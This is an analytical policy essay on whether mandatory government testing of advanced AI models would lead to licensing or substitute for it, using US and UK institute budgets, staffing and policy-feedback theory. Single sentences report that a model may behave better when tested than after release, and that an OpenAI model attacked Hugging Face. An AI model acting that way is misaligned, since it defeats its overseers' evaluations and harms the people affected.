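# Policy feedback from AI testing institutions: whether mandatory testing leads to licensing or replaces it

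## What testing without a veto is, and how a policy changes its own politics

An AI testing institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, often before their developers release them. Its staff might measure how much a model helps someone trying to break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The United States has a centre in the Commerce Department that began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. "The US centre" here refers to it under all three names.

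Companies give these two institutes access voluntarily. A government could instead pass an access-only testing mandate, which would legally require developers to let government test their models without giving it the power to block or delay their release. Licensing goes further by prohibiting developers from releasing a model, or in some designs even training one, without prior official approval.

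Mandatory testing without a veto could make licensing more or less likely. Political scientists study such questions as policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on the resources, interests and beliefs that determine later policy.

### One model under three sets of rules

An imaginary developer wants to release a model on 1 June. In April, government testers get a copy with its safeguards switched off and find that it can plan and carry out most of an attack on a waterworks' control system.

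Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides whether to hand over a model, which version to provide and when. After the finding, it can repair the model, postpone the launch or go ahead on 1 June, and it can withhold its next model if the episode annoys its executives. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave the US centre, CAISI, a mandate to establish voluntary agreements with developers, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. By May 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all signed one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In its announcement that month, CAISI wrote that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but a voluntary agreement cannot guarantee that they always will.

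Under an access-only testing mandate, the developer must hand over the model rather than choose whether to offer it, and faces a penalty such as a fine if it refuses. The testers reach the same finding in April. Officials can warn the waterworks, brief ministers, pressure the developer and, if the statute allows it, publish the result. But the law gives them no power to stop the developer from releasing the model unchanged on 1 June.

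A mandatory waiting period can blur this definition. If developers must hand over models sixty days before release, every launch waits sixty days, but the government has no power to delay a launch as long as the period ends automatically, whatever the testers find. Once an official can pause the waiting period, the government has a small veto.

In May 2026, the White House considered a design close to access-only. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) relays a New York Times report that officials were considering having the intelligence and cyber agencies review new models, without necessarily blocking their release. Hatheway objects that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight. That is hard to dispute on the day a model is released, so the case for an access-only mandate has to rest on what the testing changes later.

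Under licensing, the developer can only hope to release the model on 1 June. It must apply for approval, and the government can use the April finding to refuse or to impose conditions. If the government does nothing, the model stays unreleased. This is a large part of the difference from an access-only mandate, which lets the release go ahead if the regulator does not act. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had something like licensing in mind in May 2026 when he compared a proposed framework with the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs (Jordamøn 2026, *LLMs on Lockdown*).

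The regimes differ in who decides whether a model is tested and who decides whether it is released. A fourth combination is therefore possible, in which a government can stop a model but has no right to test it. This happened in the United States in 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, two models from Anthropic. The US centre seems to have tested the model at issue days earlier, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The restrictions were temporary, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. A government without licensing can still have ways to stop a model, and politicians who can use export controls in an emergency may feel less need for a standing approval system.

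### Stepping stone or substitute

Two predictions about access-only mandates compete.

The stepping-stone prediction is that mandatory testing builds what a licensing authority needs. It builds capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money, equipment and legal competence a public body needs to do its work. It produces a record of what models can do. It also creates a constituency, a group that benefits from a policy or institution and will act politically to defend it. When somebody later proposes licensing, the expensive parts already exist, so it looks like a small step. Someone who accepts this prediction expects that, after five years, the legislature will have amended the law at least once to attach a consequence to a bad result, other agencies will have written the institute's tests into their own rules, and legislators will cite its findings when they argue for a veto.

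Some existing law already rests on a similar argument. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's Senate Bill 53, a transparency law for developers of advanced AI, aims to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform future policy.

Under the substitute prediction, testing satisfies voters' and legislators' demand for action. After five years the institute may well be larger and busier, but the law is the same. Companies praise the institute, and opponents of licensing cite it as proof that the state is already watching. The institute's leaders have come to like a job in which nobody sues them for refusing an approval or blames them for granting one.

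Testing would grow under both predictions, so the number of evaluations, which is the easiest evidence to count, is nearly useless for choosing between them. The US centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations under a voluntary programme by May 2026, by its own count, but this is consistent with both an early stage of a licensing authority and a comfortable substitute for one. Better evidence would be whether anything in law depends on a test result, how people use the institute in arguments once a licensing bill has been proposed, and which side the companies take.

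Even a licensing law passed in year five would not prove that mandatory testing led to it, because a disaster in year four might have produced the same law in a country with no testing. To credit the mandate, one would want to compare two similar countries, one with compulsory testing and one without, that went through the same events. The conclusion also depends on how long one observes. An institute could serve as a substitute for licensing for eight years and then, after a shock, turn out to have the only staff capable of running a licensing system. An observer who stopped at year five would have wrongly concluded that testing had replaced licensing.

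### How policies make politics

E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, wrote in a 1935 book on tariffs that "new policies create a new politics". Until then, scholars had usually explained policy as the result of politics, with legislators passing laws in response to pressure groups. Schattschneider added that policy also shapes politics. Campbell begins the history of the field with that book and traces it to the typologies of Theodore Lowi and James Q. Wilson, who argued that different types of policy produce different patterns of political mobilization.

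Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, doubted that a short list of policy types could predict much, and instead divided the mechanisms of policy feedback into two kinds. Resource effects come from what a policy gives people, such as money, staff, authority or access to decision makers, and from the incentives it creates, such as a reason to organise. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from a policy, such as whether a problem is serious, whether government can handle it, and whom to blame. Both kinds can affect officials, organised interests or the general public, so there are six ways a policy can influence later politics.

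American Civil War pensions, a case Pierson takes from the sociologist Theda Skocpol, show both mechanisms at work on one policy. After Congress made the pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand still better ones. This feedback was self-reinforcing, meaning that the policy's effects increased support for keeping or extending it. Middle-class reformers, however, saw the pensions as a patronage scandal and turned against federal social spending in general. Their reaction was an example of self-undermining feedback, in which a policy's effects reduce support for it or increase demand for something else.

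Either kind of feedback could lead to licensing, so the two terms do not correspond neatly to the two predictions about testing. Feedback that makes everyone want to keep an access-only mandate supports the substitute prediction, while feedback that makes them want to extend it supports the stepping-stone prediction. Self-undermining feedback could also lead to licensing, if people come to demand a veto instead.

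Pierson's examples also suggest that official capacity built for one task may be of little use for another. In the 1930s, Swedish officials could build on an established system of public works to create jobs through public spending, as John Maynard Keynes advocated. Britain had built its administration around unemployment insurance, which prepared it to pay more unemployment benefit but did little to help it create jobs. Similarly, a licensing authority could use people who test AI models, but it would also need people who can write refusals that withstand a court challenge, and a testing institute has no reason to hire them.

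On organised interests, Pierson observes that governments that intervene in an industry often come to depend on information and skilled people the industry controls, which gives the industry influence over policy. In AI testing, this takes the form of access dependence, a tester's need for the goodwill of the firms it tests. Policies can also prompt their opponents to organise. Pierson cites the political scientist David Vogel on the American regulatory laws of the early 1970s, which applied across many industries and so gave executives a common cause. Business groups such as the Business Roundtable formed or revived in response.

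The general public reacts to a policy only if it notices an outcome and can trace that outcome to something the government did. Pierson took these two conditions, visibility and traceability, from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. Voters can react to a testing institute's alarming results only if the institute publishes them. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments of models. Whatever the reason, the decision closed off one of the six routes.

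Pierson conceded that the studies he reviewed were illustrations, and that nobody knew how common these effects were or under what conditions they appeared. His scheme is good for identifying where to look for them, but it can't be used to predict what one will find.

### Why early choices stick

Seven years later, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) examined why policies are so hard to reverse. He borrowed the idea of increasing returns from economics. In a process with increasing returns, each step along a path makes the next step along the same path more likely, because the benefits of staying on it rise relative to the alternatives.

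He illustrates it with a very large urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. When the urn holds *r* red and *b* black balls, the chance that the next draw is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*). That chance starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one red draw and 3/4 after two. The chance that the first ten draws are all red is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 for ten heads in a row with a fair coin.

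Chance in the early draws has a lasting effect on the mixture, while later draws matter little, since adding one ball to an urn of 1,000 changes the proportion by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Each run settles into a stable mixture, but nobody can predict which one.

The economist Brian Arthur listed four conditions under which technologies behave like this: set-up costs are high, people get better at using what they already have, each user gains when others make the same choice, and people back the option they expect to win. Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, applied these conditions to institutions and policies. The American state pension, Pierson's example in the 1993 article, shows how strong the result can be. Today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so a switch to private savings would make one generation pay twice, once for its parents and once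 for itself. Reagan could not overcome that problem. Britain's comparable scheme was too young to have created it on the same scale, and Thatcher shifted a good deal of pension provision to the private sector.

The same conditions are easy to imagine in AI testing. Secure facilities and test suites are expensive to set up, testers improve with practice, and companies that expect a testing regime to last will hire compliance teams for it.

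Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists sceptical of arguments from increasing returns, argued that only avoidable lock-in is worth worrying about, and that markets mostly prevent it because investors who spot a better long-run option can profit by backing it. Pierson replied that, whatever its merits for markets, this argument applies poorly to politics. Investors cannot patent a better constitution and profit from it, politicians have short time horizons, competition between institutions is weak, and political rules are usually designed to favour the status quo. Pierson's reply seems right as far as it goes, and it supports the claim that a testing mandate would be hard to undo.

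Stickiness alone, however, does not favour either prediction, because the theory does not identify which path a country is on. In the urn, black balls would represent tests after which nothing happened, and red balls tests after which government acted. If the urn is even roughly accurate, the first two or three alarming results under a new mandate would matter far more than the thirtieth. When a government ignores the first of them, companies, legislators and its own testers learn to expect that alarming results will not lead to action.

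### Four ways an institution can change

Institutions that last still change, often without anyone repealing them. *Beyond Continuity* (Streeck and Thelen, 2005) collected studies of such change in rich economies, including Jacob Hacker's chapter on "policy drift" in the American welfare state. In the book's introduction, Streeck and Thelen wrote that scholars in their field tended to understate change and treat whatever they saw as minor adjustment. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, took four modes of change from the book and asked when each occurs. The examples below are theirs.

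Layering means adding new rules or bodies while keeping the old ones. For example, a school system might keep its neighbourhood schools and add vouchers. Over time, the vouchers may draw money and pupils away from those schools, even though nobody voted to abolish them.

Drift is a change in what a policy achieves because circumstances change while its rules or resources do not. Mahoney and Thelen credit the concept to Hacker. For example, Japan's Liberal Democratic Party left the allocation of parliamentary seats largely alone as people moved to the cities, so rural votes gained weight. Inaction can be a convenient strategy because it leaves no vote on the record.

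Conversion means turning an existing institution to new purposes. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission, and new leaders slowly made it a broad community organisation under the same name.

Displacement means replacing an existing rule or institution with another. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow, as in China, where market institutions spread by competing with the state-controlled economy and drawing people away from it.

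Mahoney and Thelen, adapting a scheme of Hacker's, say the mode of change depends on how strong the veto players are (the people or bodies able to block a change in the rules) and how much discretion officials have in interpreting and enforcing the rule. Strong veto players rule out a direct attack on a rule, which leaves additions at the edges or neglect. Wide discretion lets a rule's effect change while its wording stays the same. The last column of this table applies their scheme to an access-only mandate.

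| Veto players | Discretion in applying the rule | Likely mode | What it could mean for an access-only testing mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low | Layering | The legislature leaves the testing duty alone and adds an approval rule for the riskiest models |
| Strong | High | Drift | The duty covers models on release, developers use their strongest models in-house, and nobody updates the law |
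| Weak | Low | Displacement | A new government repeals the mandate and enacts licensing |
| Weak | High | Conversion | Officials decide that a test is unfinished until they are satisfied, and developers wait |

Of these four rows, only drift cannot end in something like licensing. The scheme predicts drift when a mandate is vaguely worded and the country has many veto points, as the United States does. A British government with a solid majority in the House of Commons faces fewer obstacles, so an identical mandate might develop quite differently there. The scheme also suggests that drafting matters more than it seems to, since a tightly worded mandate in the United States at least points towards layering.

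The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of Mahoney and Thelen's own cases, fits their table awkwardly, and it is the case that advocates of the stepping stone would most like to use. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 created the commission as a compromise, weak more or less by design. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, judges read the law expansively, and a weak rule became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. That looks like conversion in a country with many veto players, where the table predicts drift or layering.

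The parallel with testing is still weaker than it looks. The Civil Rights Act banned employment discrimination, so judges had a substantive rule to interpret broadly. An access-only mandate requires developers to hand over a model but doesn't define what makes a model safe. A court could strictly enforce that requirement without ever restricting the model's release.

### What the American and British institutes can compel

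The AI evidence here comes from the American and British institutes, neither of which had legal power over developers in mid-2026. The table includes the Commerce Department for comparison.

| Body | Can it compel access to a model? | Can it block or delay a release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | No; developers take part under voluntary agreements | No; neither agencies nor companies have to act on its findings | Tom's Hardware, Transformer |
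| UK AI Security Institute | No; it has no direct regulatory powers | No | Transformer |
| US Commerce Department, the centre's parent | The centre's agreements give it no such power | It has done so, through export controls on Anthropic's models | Transformer, Financial Express |

Neither institute, then, operates a pure access-only mandate. Tom's Hardware reported that bills to give the US centre permanent legal standing had not passed by May 2026. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) reports that the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require independent evaluation of advanced models. An independent evaluator need not be a government body, though, and a bill has none of the feedback effects Pierson described until it becomes policy. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that AEI's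 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) characterises by transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are duties to give the government information rather than access to a model. American and British practice does not settle the question for the European Union, China or other Asian governments that have their own rules or institutes. A pure access-only mandate in any of them would be the closest thing to a direct test.

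The American and British evidence therefore comes from testing that companies agreed to, and any lesson for mandatory testing is an extrapolation. The evidence probably overstates access dependence, because an offended company can leave a voluntary programme. A mandate would reduce that dependence but not end it, since testers would still need the developer's engineers to explain how the model works. The evidence probably also understates corporate hostility, because companies that sign voluntary agreements have decided they can live with them. A mandate would also cover unwilling companies and might lead them to organise, as the laws of the 1970s did.

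Voluntary testing is also easier to undo. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section about the US centre's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website in May 2026 and gave no explanation. A department can quietly let an agreement lapse in much the same way. A statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it, so the status quo bias that Pierson describes would protect compulsory testing both from its opponents and from those who want to turn it into licensing.

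## How testing builds staff and expertise

A legislature can pass a licensing law in a few months, but training a hundred experienced model testers takes longer. If an access-only mandate is already in place when politicians decide they want a veto over releases, the government might already have the staff to enforce one. This is the best practical argument for the stepping-stone prediction, but it relies on two assumptions that are less certain than they seem: that a duty on developers produces skilled staff in government, and that licensing mostly requires skill at testing.

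### From a legal duty to a skilled workforce

Under voluntary agreements, a testing institute cannot know how many models it will receive next year, because any developer can decide to stop submitting them. A legal duty to submit models makes the workload more predictable. If a statute covers every model above some threshold, and six companies each release two such models a year, the institute can plan for twelve evaluations and request the staff to carry them out.

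The US testing centre may not get more staff under mandatory testing, because the duty binds developers and not the people who write budgets. Budget requests from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre, have varied widely from year to year. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) requested 44 posts and $47.7 million for AI research, testing and standards. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested no increases, and its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requested 34 new posts for the centre. Such changes make it hard to build a team steadily, and Congress's decisions on the requests add further uncertainty.

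All this happened under a voluntary programme. A mandate would stabilise funding only if the statute also required the government to test every covered model, because otherwise an institute could respond to a budget cut by testing fewer models. Developers would have little reason to object to that under an access-only mandate, since the imaginary developer's model would still launch on 1 June whether or not the testers had finished. Companies want a licensing agency to have enough staff because a shortage of reviewers delays their launches.

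At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that government struggles to recruit people who can test and evaluate models because they could easily make more money in the private sector. He wanted an organisation able to attract talented people for "tours of duty", and he agreed that this would take more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). NIST budgeted most of its new scientific and technical posts at $143,913 a year and the more senior ones at $169,279.

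The centre has tried to get around the problem by borrowing people. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, it invited AI experts in December 2025 to join as guest researchers or through nonprofit organisations, as well as through ordinary federal hiring. Borrowed experts can run tests, but they take what they have learned with them when they leave. Compulsory testing might make recruitment a little easier, though it would not raise pay. Transformer suggests that a firm legal footing would help the US centre attract talent, and a job that does not depend on a company's goodwill is presumably more attractive too.

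The people an institute hires learn mostly by testing, and much of what they learn is how tests go wrong. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists several ways this can happen. A model may have seen the test questions during training, or it may behave better during testing than after release. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, tends to cover only the scenarios somebody thought of. The paper compares this with financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. Testers who have examined many models are more likely to notice when a new model's results are suspiciously good.

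The US centre's forty-odd evaluations would give one stable team plenty of practice. People outside the centre have gained some practice too. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes a taskforce through which evaluators from other agencies can take part, so those agencies could retain some expertise if the centre shrank. When staff leave, an institute can keep its software and written procedures, but it loses their judgement about when a result looks wrong.

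### What turnover does to a testing staff

A simple formula shows how much retention matters. Let S(t) be the number of staff in year t, *a* the share who leave each year, and *h* the number of people hired each year. Then

S(t+1) = (1 − a)S(t) + h

The staff grows as long as more people arrive each year (h) than leave (aS), and it levels off at S = h/a. If the chance of leaving is the same every year, the average stay is 1/a years.

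Suppose two institutes start with no staff and each hires 30 people a year. One loses 25% of its staff each year and the other loses 50%. These numbers are hypothetical.

| Yearly attrition | Staff in year 1 | Staff in year 3 | Staff in year 5 | Settles at | Of whom, with at least two years' service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | 69 | 92 | 120 | 68 |
| 50% | 30 | 53 | 58 | 60 | 15 |

Doubling attrition halves the eventual staff from 120 to 60 and reduces the number of experienced people even more. Once the staff has settled, the share with at least two years' service is (1 − a)², where a is the annual attrition rate. That share is 56% at the lower rate and 25% at the higher one, so the number of experienced people falls from about 68 to 15, a loss that headcount alone understates.

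This makes Kratsios's tours of duty look less attractive. If the average tour lasts two years, half the staff leave each year, and NIST would need to hire 17 people a year to keep its 34 new posts filled. With an average stay of four years, it would need to hire eight or nine. A break in hiring also shrinks the staff faster when turnover is high. Two years without recruitment would cut the first institute from 120 people to 68, and the second from 60 to 15.

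Some turnover is useful. AI changes quickly, and a tester who recently worked for a developer may understand current models better than someone who left industry eight years ago. People who finish a tour may return later or take their experience to another agency. But a new licensing authority would need a core of people who remember why earlier tests failed, and a staff on short tours has few of them.

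### What the American and British institutes can spend

Congress has kept the US centre small. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two fiscal years, according to FedScoop. The official statement accompanying the 2026 appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

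| Body and period | Money | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million a year | Less than a third of the UK institute's | FedScoop, Transformer |
| US centre, 2026, including a government loan | About $15 million | As above | Transformer |
| US centre, fiscal 2027 request | $27 million | 34 more posts | NIST |
| All NIST work on AI, including the centre, fiscal 2026 | $56 million | 93 posts | NIST |
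| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Roughly $80 million to $90 million, implied by comparisons with the US centre | More than three times the US centre's | ABC News, Transformer |

Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, while the other estimate puts it at eight times. The difference is mostly due to a $10 million loan that the US centre got from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, to spend over two years. Counting half the loan each year raises the American budget from $10 million to $15 million, and six times $15 million is close to eight times $10 million.

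If Transformer's ratios are right, the British institute also has more money per employee, though less than twice as much. This matters because testing requires spending on more than salaries. Of the $16 million increase that NIST requested for the centre, only about $5 million would pay for staff and their benefits. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, other outside services, communications and equipment. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the planned total as $28 million rather than $27 million. It also shows that the centre would grow while requested funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole fell about $115 million below the 2026 level.

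The difference in funding may already be affecting results. Transformer reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' technical documents listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US centre. This is limited evidence, because companies choose what to include in those documents and the US centre does some of its testing in classified settings. But it is consistent with the British institute having three times as many staff.

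### What Congress would pay for

Some members of Congress want to spend more on the US centre. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and four colleagues introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026; H.R. 9363), which would establish the centre in law. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House science committee backed the bill unanimously. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, double the centre's recent appropriation but $7 million less than NIST had requested for 2027. The authorisation would only permit this spending, and Congress would decide separately how much money to provide.

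Obernolte thinks the centre needs far more money. He offered an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million a year, but the House Science Committee lists it as withdrawn. FedScoop reports that he explained the withdrawal by saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer attributes it to a procedural rule that kept the committee from going above $20 million, and both explanations may be true. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want the money to endanger the bill. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment. OpenAI has also asked for more testing money.

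This could be self-reinforcing feedback, with a small testing programme gaining supporters who want to expand it. Fear of the models could also explain it. At the July hearing, Obernolte cited OpenAI's disclosure, made that week, that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. The committee had voted before that disclosure but after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, which Transformer says raised interest in more consistent regulation. The vote alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

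The bill's supporters also limited what the extra staff could do. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee took up and then amended, would keep testing voluntary and give the centre's director no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. No federal, state or local government could use information that a developer gave the centre to regulate the developer's related activities. The section would expire after five years.

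Congress would therefore pay for more testers while forbidding them to become regulators, which is close to the substitute prediction. The bill still leaves some room for testing to become a stepping stone to licensing, because the Commerce Department could study whether the centre should have more authority and would have to report to Congress every year on gaps in the centre's staff. The department could also hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries as high as the Vice President's. That would help with recruitment, though 15 people are a small share of the staff that $100 million could support.

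### What licensing needs that testing does not teach

Carpenter and Ezell use the term approval regulation for a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Their main example is the US Food and Drug Administration. They doubt that advanced AI is ready for such a system, for two main reasons. The first is that tests for catastrophic risks from AI have no well-established warning signs to look for, whereas drug regulators know many of the harms a drug might cause, such as liver damage, and can use large trials to measure how often they occur. The second is that rigorous tests and restrictions on development or release are difficult to enforce.

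A testing institute works directly on the first of these problems, and this is where the stepping-stone prediction is most convincing. Its staff learn how to design informative tests and how models behave when someone tries to misuse them, and they could take that expertise to a licensing authority. Better tests would also weaken one of the strongest arguments against having such an authority.

Staff at the AI testing institutes would need to adapt their skills somewhat to work at a licensing authority modelled on the FDA. The institutes run tests themselves, whereas the FDA's staff review a very large file of evidence from trials that drug companies run. Running tests is good preparation for this work, but reviewers would also need to notice what is missing from another organisation's evidence.

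Licensing also requires legal and procedural skills that a scientist may not learn from years of writing excellent evaluation reports. In the imaginary waterworks case, officials who want to refuse a licence after the April finding need a legal standard that the model fails. They have to give the developer a chance to respond, explain why a rival's similar model won approval in March, and finish before the deadline. If the developer appeals, a judge may ask why completing 70% of the attack is too dangerous when completing 60% was acceptable.

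Officials would also have to define what a licence covers. A drug is a particular molecule, but a developer or customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after its release. Carpenter and Ezell see this as a basic difficulty, because the regulator must decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Testers can say which changes make a model more dangerous, but somebody else has to turn their advice into a rule that companies can follow and courts can apply.

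The 34 posts that NIST requested for 2027 reflect this division of labour. Twenty-nine are scientific or technical, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. The other five are for management, analysis and support. None of the 34 is for a lawyer or for someone to write regulations or handle appeals. That is sensible for a testing centre, and it fits Pierson's point about British unemployment insurance in the 1930s.

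Still, the missing skills are easier to find. Governments already employ many people who write rules and defend refusals in court, and could move some of them into a new authority. They employ very few people who can test an advanced AI model. An access-only mandate that built up only technical staff would therefore supply the people a licensing authority would find harder to recruit, provided they stayed.

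Carpenter and Ezell suggest that some expertise in testing may come from having a veto. They argue that a regulator's ability to write new rules for tests depends heavily on its role as gatekeeper. Because the regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would, the company tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. It also behaves well because it will need approval for its next product. An access-only institute lacks this leverage, so it may become good at its own tests while learning little about how to make companies run better ones.

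Drug regulation gives some idea of what happens when that leverage weakens. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. The FDA could still take a drug off the market, a power that an access-only institute would not have over a model. One year's drugs are thin evidence, but they suggest that requiring companies to test does not ensure that they will.

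Licensing and testing also differ in scale. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. An AI licensing authority would not need nearly that many, because there are far more banks than developers of advanced AI. But it would have to examine every application on time, whereas a testing institute can choose which models to test.

Carpenter and Ezell think lighter rules can prepare governments for approval regulation by letting them learn how to define the systems they regulate, run informative tests and detect violations. There is some historical support for this path. But they say regulation does not always move from lighter to heavier, and they warn that a severe disaster could happen while governments are still learning and leave conditions that are hard to escape.

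### Why expertise needs a reputation

Even testers with all the necessary skills might still have no influence over what happens next. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later wrote with Ezell, had examined this problem in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of American federal agencies from 1862 to 1928. He studied why some agencies had what he called autonomy, the ability to pursue their own plans and have politicians go along even when the politicians would have preferred something else.

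In Carpenter's account, an autonomous agency needs its own aims, the capacity to carry them out, and a reputation for doing something valuable that no other body can do as well. That reputation has to rest on ties to many different outside groups, because an agency with a single patron can lose its support when that patron loses interest. If farmers, merchants, professional associations and reformers all value an agency's work, a politician who attacks it will offend people in both parties.

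The Post Office is one of Carpenter's examples of success. Its officials built support for services such as rural mail delivery, and Congress later authorised it to run savings banks and parcel post despite opposition from private banks and express companies. Carpenter contrasts it with the Interior Department's Reclamation Service, which built irrigation works in the West. The Reclamation Service had capable engineers but lacked a comparable reputation and base of support, and it lost control of its programme.

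The US centre looks more like the Reclamation Service. Transformer reports that people widely credit the centre with having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Yet when the government restricted Mythos and Fable, the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and business leaders were involved in the dispute over the decision, while the centre's head held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. The ban on publishing the centre's assessments also makes it harder to earn a wider reputation, because outsiders cannot see that work.

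The British institute has better connections. According to Transformer, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These ties help explain its influence, but they are mostly with other parts of the same government, so by Carpenter's standard they would offer limited protection from a prime minister who wanted to close it. The US centre may be moving towards a similar dependence without the same influence. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this might bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared for its independence.

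Building a reputation also takes time, so turnover is a problem here too. Harvey Wiley led the Bureau of Chemistry, a forerunner of the FDA, for almost thirty years. The US centre has had several leaders since 2025, and officials on two-year tours would have little chance to become known outside the centre.

These lessons come from voluntary testing and from agencies more than a century old, so they apply only partly to mandatory testing. Compulsory access would bring testers into regular contact with every covered developer, including those that would never have volunteered. Compulsory access alone would not put testers in contact with anyone else; the statute would also have to let them share findings with the people at risk, such as waterworks operators.

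## How testing builds access channels and records that a later regulator could use

An institute keeps its test results after the testers leave. A licensing authority created five years from now could judge a new model more easily if it could look up how forty earlier ones had performed. It would also get access to the model sooner if developers already had a routine for handing one over. Whether the authority inherits these records and routines depends partly on what companies have to supply, which files the testers keep and who has permission to open them.

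### How a model reaches the testers

The American routine began in August 2024, when the US centre signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre would receive each company's major new models under the memoranda, before and after release, and planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

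OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, was one of the first models to go through this process. The American and British institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, tested it together. They wrote in their summary that they had access for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings before the release.

Testers' access to a model can vary widely. A tester with an ordinary customer's account sees what a customer sees, including the refusals. The tester needs a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. Knowing how the safeguards work also helps the tester judge how easily someone could do that. UK AISI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and that this had helped its evaluations.

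A legal duty would guarantee testers some access, but if the statute required only "access", a reluctant company could comply by giving them a customer account for three days in the week before launch. The legislature would have to specify the model version, the length of the test and the tools, and perhaps require the company to provide an engineer to answer questions. The institutes have learned what to ask for through voluntary testing, which would help whoever drafts a mandate. Under a mandate, they would also learn how companies behave when they would rather not cooperate, which they can't learn from volunteers and which a licensing authority would need to know.

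More companies joined the American channel on 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. The centre also said that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports, citing a spokesperson, that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda. By then the centre had carried out forty-odd evaluations, including some of models that were not yet public.

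The testing routine survived a change of president, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build on it. But officials rewrote its terms without a vote in Congress, which they could not have done if a statute had set minimum terms.

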